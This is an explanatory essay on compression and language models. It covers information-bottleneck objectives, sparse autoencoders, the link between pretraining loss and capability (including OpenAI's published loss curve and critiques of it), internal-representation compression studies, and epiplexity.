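I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y) = average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z))

The right-hand side is the number of extra bits needed to code the target when the receiver has Z instead of the data. Errors in the pixels count toward this number only if they change the prediction.

The objective uses mutual information, so it determines which facts Z keeps but not how easy they are to read. In 2016, Alexander Alemi and colleagues published a practical version that trains the encoder together with a classifier. Its loss is the classifier's cross-entropy plus a weighted rate, as in a VAE whose decoder predicts the label instead of the picture. The classifier has limited power, so the encoder has to store the label in a form the classifier can use.

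A codec can also serve many tasks at once if the same details are irrelevant to all of them. Yann Dubois and colleagues showed in 2021 that if cropping a picture or slightly adjusting its colours never changes the answers, the file only needs to identify the group of pictures connected by such changes, which is not enough to recover the original photograph. Their codec, built on an existing image encoder, used over 1,000 times fewer bits than JPEG on ImageNet without lowering classification accuracy.

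*LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. A small trained network compresses a conversation or document into vectors that a fixed language model reads without turning them back into words. One version learns both to reconstruct the text and to match the predictions that the language model would make with the full text. On questions about past conversations, this version reached an accuracy of 0.504 at 7.7-fold compression, compared with 0.490 for the uncompressed conversation. DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from 0.426 to 0.312 as compression rose from 2.3-fold to 9.3-fold.

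Much of this success came from Xu and colleagues choosing by hand to compress only the assistant's replies and not what the user had said. When they compressed both equally, accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.12.

On long documents, they compressed everything equally but trained the compressor on questions of the same kind as the test. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.0 at fourfold compression, 52.2 at eightfold and 40.3 at 16-fold, compared with 47.9 from the full text. The compressed text cannot contain more information than the original, so the gains at fourfold and eightfold must come from making the information easier to use and from training on the task, which the model with the full text did not receive. When the compressor was trained on questions about conversations instead, a 7-billion-parameter model still did slightly better than with the full text at fourfold compression,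 but worse at the higher ratios.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to understand a language model often train a sparse autoencoder on its activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. The encoder produces a list of numbers z that is much longer than the activation vector x, but most of them are zero. The decoder has a dictionary with one direction dⱼ for each number, and adds up the active ones:

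x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ

A common training loss is |x − x̂|² + λ Σ |zⱼ|, where λ is now a weight on sparsity. Other versions keep the k largest zⱼ and set the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry, called a feature, stands for something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city.

The bottleneck is the number of active features rather than the length of z. If the dictionary has m features, k are active, and each strength takes b bits, a simple code for z uses

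log₂ C(m, k) + kb

bits, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose the active features. With 65,536 features, 32 of them active, and 8 bits for each strength, that is 394 + 256 = 650 bits.

Training on reconstruction and sparsity alone favours ever larger dictionaries. At the extreme, the dictionary could contain every activation vector in the training data, and a single active feature would then reconstruct each one perfectly. Description length gives a reason to stop earlier, because it also counts the bits needed to send the dictionary. Suppose doubling the dictionary reduces the number of active features from 32 to 28 with the same error. The code for z then falls by 48 bits per vector, to 602. But if each feature is a direction of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, the new half of the dictionary takes 4.3 billion bits to send, so the larger dictionary reduces the total description length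 only after about 89 million vectors.

In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing sparse autoencoders by description length. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features for line segments rather than for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. A person might also find line segments meaningful, but the features of a language model are much harder to check.

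Better reconstruction has not reliably given more useful features. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders on a set of tests called SAEBench, and found that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity often did not lead to better results on practical tests. One design, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reconstructed slightly worse than others but separated concepts better. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on sparse autoencoder features for 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples or wrong labels. These probes sometimes did better on individual tasks, but had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes trained on the original activations.

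Those results don't show whether the features were wrong or merely unhelpful for the tasks. In early 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. On activations from real language models, versions with some parts fixed at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones, both on how easily the features could be interpreted (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing (0.69 against 0.72). A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the features the language model uses.

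## What a shorter code says about what a model has learned

Suppose a text contains the line "37 × 48 = 1776". A model that has learned only that the answer has four digits spreads its probability evenly over 9,000 numbers, so encoding the answer takes 13.1 bits. Learning that the last digit depends only on 7 × 8 saves 3.3 of those bits, and learning to multiply saves nearly all of them.

A model can memorise the answers to multiplication problems only when the numbers are small. There are 8.1 billion ways to multiply two five-digit numbers, and a table of the answers would take up about 33 gigabytes. No training text contains more than a tiny part of that table, but the rule for multiplication fits in a program of a few lines. The same reasoning applies to anything that affects what people write. Knowing the rules of chess helps to predict the next move in the record of a game, and following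 a proof helps to predict its last line. The best argument that a model with a shorter code understands more is that a model can keep improving on new text only by using the regularities that produced it.

The idea is older than large language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers from the late 1990s onwards, some of which treat compression and intelligence as equivalent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that most methods in modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

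Code length weights each regularity by how often it comes up and how many bits it saves each time. If a sum like 37 × 48 appears once in a million tokens, learning to multiply saves 0.000013 bits per token. Learning where programmers put blank lines might save 0.01 bits per token, hundreds of times as much. A small fall in the average code length could therefore reflect either a major new ability or better prediction of formatting.

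### Correlation, cause and internal structure

When people say that better compression means more understanding, they may mean that models with lower cross-entropy loss tend to be more capable. They may also mean that lowering the loss makes a model more capable, or that we can tell from a low loss how the model works inside. Each claim needs different evidence.

Measuring loss and ability in many models is enough to show that they are correlated, but not that one causes the other, because a developer who spends more on computing and data usually improves both. In one sense the cause is clear, since a newly trained language model gets all its abilities from training that lowers its loss. But some ways of lowering the loss add no ability. For example, giving a model more of the preceding text improves its predictions without changing the model. A capable model can also have a high loss. Ivanov's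 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could be arbitrarily capable.

The loss also doesn't determine a model's internal structure. One model could store the 81 products of the digits 1 to 9 in a table, and another could calculate them by repeated addition. If both models give the same probabilities for text that uses only these products, they have the same code length on that text, and their code lengths could differ only on text with larger numbers. Similarly, latent-variable models can have equal likelihoods but different latent variables.

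### Bits per character and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues measured how well 31 public language models compressed recent text and compared this with each model's average score on standard tests. Nineteen of the models were general-purpose, nine were for program code and three were for mathematics.

| Ability | Text compressed | Characters | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 131 million | 5 |
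| Coding | Program code, mainly Python | 98 million | 3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics papers | 101 million | 4 |

The text was the newest available, dating from June to October 2023, and was chosen so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Compression was measured in bits per character because models divide text into tokens of different lengths. For example, a model that needs 3.2 bits per token, with four characters per token, uses 0.8 bits per character. A model that needs 3.5 bits per token, with five characters per token, uses only 0.7 bits per character, so it compresses the text better despite using more bits per token.

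The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each of the three areas. A straight line therefore accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in scores, even though the models came from different organisations and had different sizes, tokenizers and training data. The relationship was also linear for most of the individual tests.

Huang and colleagues do not have the data to support their claim that this is a universal principle. They left out poorly trained models, whose scores would have been too noisy. They also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, so the results don't cover tasks that need long documents. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because a test score cannot exceed 100 percent and bits per character cannot fall below the entropy of the text. Huang and colleagues also did not count the bits needed to send the models' parameters,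 which for large models can far exceed the savings on the text.

The most important limit is that they tested mainly base models, which have only been pretrained to predict text. They reasoned that later training changes how a model answers questions but leaves its intelligence relatively fixed, a common belief at the time. Reasoning models, which are further trained to work through problems at length before answering, have since made that assumption much less plausible.

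### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that the company had kept out of the models' training data. The figures are log-perplexities, which are cross-entropies in nats per token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The table uses three of these figures, taken from a short news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

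| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.1 |

The last model would compress the code to about 16 percent smaller than GPT-4 could, if both divide it into the same tokens. According to the summary, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 nats. This forecast assumes that ability continues to follow loss, but there is no theory of which abilities appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the vertical axis each ability would fall.

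*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in computing should instead bring smaller falls over time, because each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove.

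Loss fell unevenly before the break. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 nats, as much as the fitted line falls in more than three years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI may have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which could explain the break. If so, the average rate over the whole period may be a better guide than either slope. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 nats in about four years, or roughly 0.06 nats a year.

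The explanation fits the timing, and gw presents it only as the default until another explanation does better. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

### What the loss curve leaves out

There are several reasons to doubt the measurements. For GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice as large a vocabulary as GPT-4's, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that compressed it as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could therefore have hidden some progress in the years when the curve was flat. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may partly reflect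 how it was measured. One reason he gives is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. Loss is the entropy plus the divergence of the model from the source, and only the divergence can fall. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token would have removed almost half of what GPT-4 still had to learn if the entropy were 0.6, but only a quarter if it were 0.3.

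The curve also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's own loss curve, published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), also falls over time. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. OpenAI also says in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, does not reduce perplexity.

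Benchmark scores improved during the years when loss was nearly flat. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including the ECI, seemingly because of reasoning models. Those models showed a one-off jump in performance and also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

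The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but the ECI stayed on trend. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

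### How much ability changes at the same loss

Ivanov measured the gap between loss and ability directly, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so Ivanov could calculate each base model's loss on text newer than its training data. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a finished model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the scores.

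At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so models with no improvement in pretraining loss would still have gained ability at about 52 percent of that rate (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Measuring loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other text made little difference to this estimate. That weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve covers only code, but does not rule it out, because Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

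Ivanov asked what would happen if developers agreed to limit their models' loss, as Pachocki proposes. If the result carried over to the leading companies' models, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts we can assume this, especially since developers under a limit would put more effort into the other methods. The 19 models also differ in ways the formula leaves out, such as how much computing they use for each answer. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat loss as a complete measure of ability, and a useful forecast must also include the later training.

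### Compression inside the network

The code length of a text depends only on the probabilities the model outputs, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model. The vectors in the network's layers may discard much of the input. A model can be good at lossless compression of text because its internal representation is a good lossy compression of the input, keeping only what helps to predict the next tokens.

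Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, studied these internal vectors with the information bottleneck. They call I(X; Z) the complexity of a representation Z, where X is the input, and I(Y; Z) its expressivity, where Y is the text that follows. Estimating either one means measuring how the vectors spread out, which they do as follows:

1. Rescale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
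2. Pick a set of n reference directions at random.
3. For each vector, turn its closeness to the reference directions into n probabilities that add up to 1, with the nearest directions getting the most.
4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in a sample of text and calculate the entropy of the average. Divide by log n, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Do the same for only those tokens that share a label, such as one particular input token, and subtract the average of these entropies over the labels.

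The result, averaged over the layers, is the estimated mutual information between the vectors and the label. An invented example has four reference directions and a text with two equally common words. If the vectors for one word fall evenly near the first two directions and those for the other fall evenly near the last two, the overall entropy is 2 bits and the entropy for each word is 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit, or 0.5 after dividing by log₂ 4.

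Conklin and colleagues applied this to OLMo2 7B, an open language model, at many points during its pretraining, using 10,000 samples of web text. The vectors first gained information about the text to come. They then slowly lost information about the input and approached what the paper treats as the limit of optimal compression, at about the time the loss levelled off. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little in this later phase.

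They then compared finished models and found that how close a model came to the limit correlated significantly with its performance on six benchmarks, across six families of models. They also estimated how much information the vectors contain about which responses people prefer. Across 47 models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance, so it accounts for about 58 percent of the variance. Models in the same family share much of their data and training methods, so 47 models give fewer than 47 independent comparisons. We also can't tell from this correlation whether adding preference information to a model would improve its scores.

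### The dispute over compression during training

The two phases match a prediction that Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky made in 2015. They expected networks to fit their labels first and then compress the input, and they expected this compression to improve performance on new data. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues then showed that the compression phase could depend on the kind of unit a network uses. Some units can output only values between −1 and 1. As their weights grow, most of their outputs move close to −1 or 1, so measurements made by sorting outputs into bins show less and less information. In networks whose units had no upper limit, the phase generally did not appear, although the networks could still learn the task. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues also argued in 2019 that networks do not necessarily need to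 compress to generalise.

A network without added noise usually gives different inputs at least slightly different vectors. With exact numbers, Z then identifies the input, so I(X; Z) stays at the full entropy of the input throughout training. "Compression" here means a fall in a limited-resolution estimate of I(X; Z), which depends on how closely the vectors cluster. Clustering may affect what later layers can use, but it does not show that the network has discarded information.

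Conklin and colleagues extend the question to large language models, which earlier work had not done. Their estimator also has limited resolution. It rescales every vector to length 1, so it treats (1, 0) and (100, 0) as the same vector, and anything a model stores in a vector's length counts as forgotten. Many transformers rescale their vectors before using them, which makes length less important but not irrelevant.

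The labels cause a larger problem. A vector inside a language model can depend on all the preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so Conklin and colleagues could not estimate information about the whole context. They used labels of at most four tokens, and a single token for most results. Suppose a model's vector for "bank" differs depending on whether a river was mentioned 50 words earlier. If the label is only the token "bank", this difference adds nothing to the estimated complexity, even though the model has kept information about its input. A model that retains a lot of distant context could therefore appear highly compressed.

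The limit is also only a stand-in for the true information-bottleneck limit. If Z is computed from X alone, it cannot have more information about Y than about X, so I(Y; Z) is at most I(X; Z). Conklin and colleagues define optimality as the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z), which is 1 at this limit. They acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true one. For example, let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 11 percent of the time. Storing X exactly takes 1 bit but gives only 0.5 bits about Y, a ratio of 0.5. Noisier representations give slightly more information about Y per bit stored about X, but none can have a ratio above (1 − 2 × 0.11)², or about 0.61. An optimal representation would therefore look far from optimal by this measure.

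With shortened labels, the line is not a strict bound. Suppose the next token depends only on the word before last, and a vector stores only that word. The vector has information about Y, but it may have none about the single input token used as X, which would make the ratio infinite. The results show that the geometry of OLMo2's vectors changed in a consistent way during training, and the correlations suggest that this geometry is related to performance. But they do not establish that language models compress their input optimally.

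### Structure and apparent randomness

A model can reach the same final loss on two texts even though it learned much more from one than from the other. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* addresses this by dividing a description of data into the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract and the remainder, which looks random to that learner.

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is defined using a two-part code. Among all the models that can run within a given computing limit, we choose the one that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data. The data's epiplexity is the number of bits used to encode the chosen model, and its time-bounded entropy is the number of bits used to encode the data given that model.

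The computing limit matters because a short program can produce data that look random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short string, its seed, into a very long one. With unlimited time, we could try every seed and describe the long string in a few bits by giving its seed. A learner with limited time cannot find the seed, so nearly all the long string's bits count as time-bounded entropy.

A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to add up the loss above its final level during training. Prequential coding uses the same sum to estimate the description length of a network. The numbers below are invented. Each dataset has five blocks of 1,000 tokens, and the entries are a model's losses, in bits per token, the first time it processes each block.

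| Block | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total bits | 17,000 | 11,000 |
| Bits at the final loss | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Estimated epiplexity | 7,000 | 1,000 |

Both datasets end at 2 bits per token, so the final loss does not distinguish them. Dataset B could be a stream of random choices among four symbols. A model soon learns that there are four equally common symbols, and then has nothing more to learn. On dataset A, the model keeps learning new patterns for much longer. The paper also describes a more rigorous estimate, made by training a second network to match the first and adding up the divergence between their predictions.

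Epiplexity can also increase when the loss gets worse. The total entropy of a pair of variables is the same whichever one comes first, but some orders are harder to learn than others. In the paper's experiments, certain orders of the same data led a model to extract more structure and perform better on unfamiliar data, despite a higher training loss. A lower loss therefore does not always mean that a model has learned more.

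A learner can even find more structure than the process that produced the data contains. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. With enough computing power, an observer could predict the grid exactly by running the rules. An observer with less computing power does better to learn to recognise the patterns that emerge, such as groups of cells that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet.

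If models can reuse such structure elsewhere, data with high epiplexity should be better to train on. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that its estimates of epiplexity correlate with performance on data unlike the training data. It also uses these estimates to explain why training on text transfers to more kinds of task than training on images, and why some methods of selecting training data for language models work.

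The paper warns that epiplexity measures information and does not guarantee success on any specific task. If a text repeats a list of a thousand random passwords many times, storing the list in the model shortens the code for every later repetition. The best description therefore puts the passwords in the model, where they count towards epiplexity. A model trained on this text would have a low final loss and a good deal of extracted "structure", but almost none of it would help with another text.
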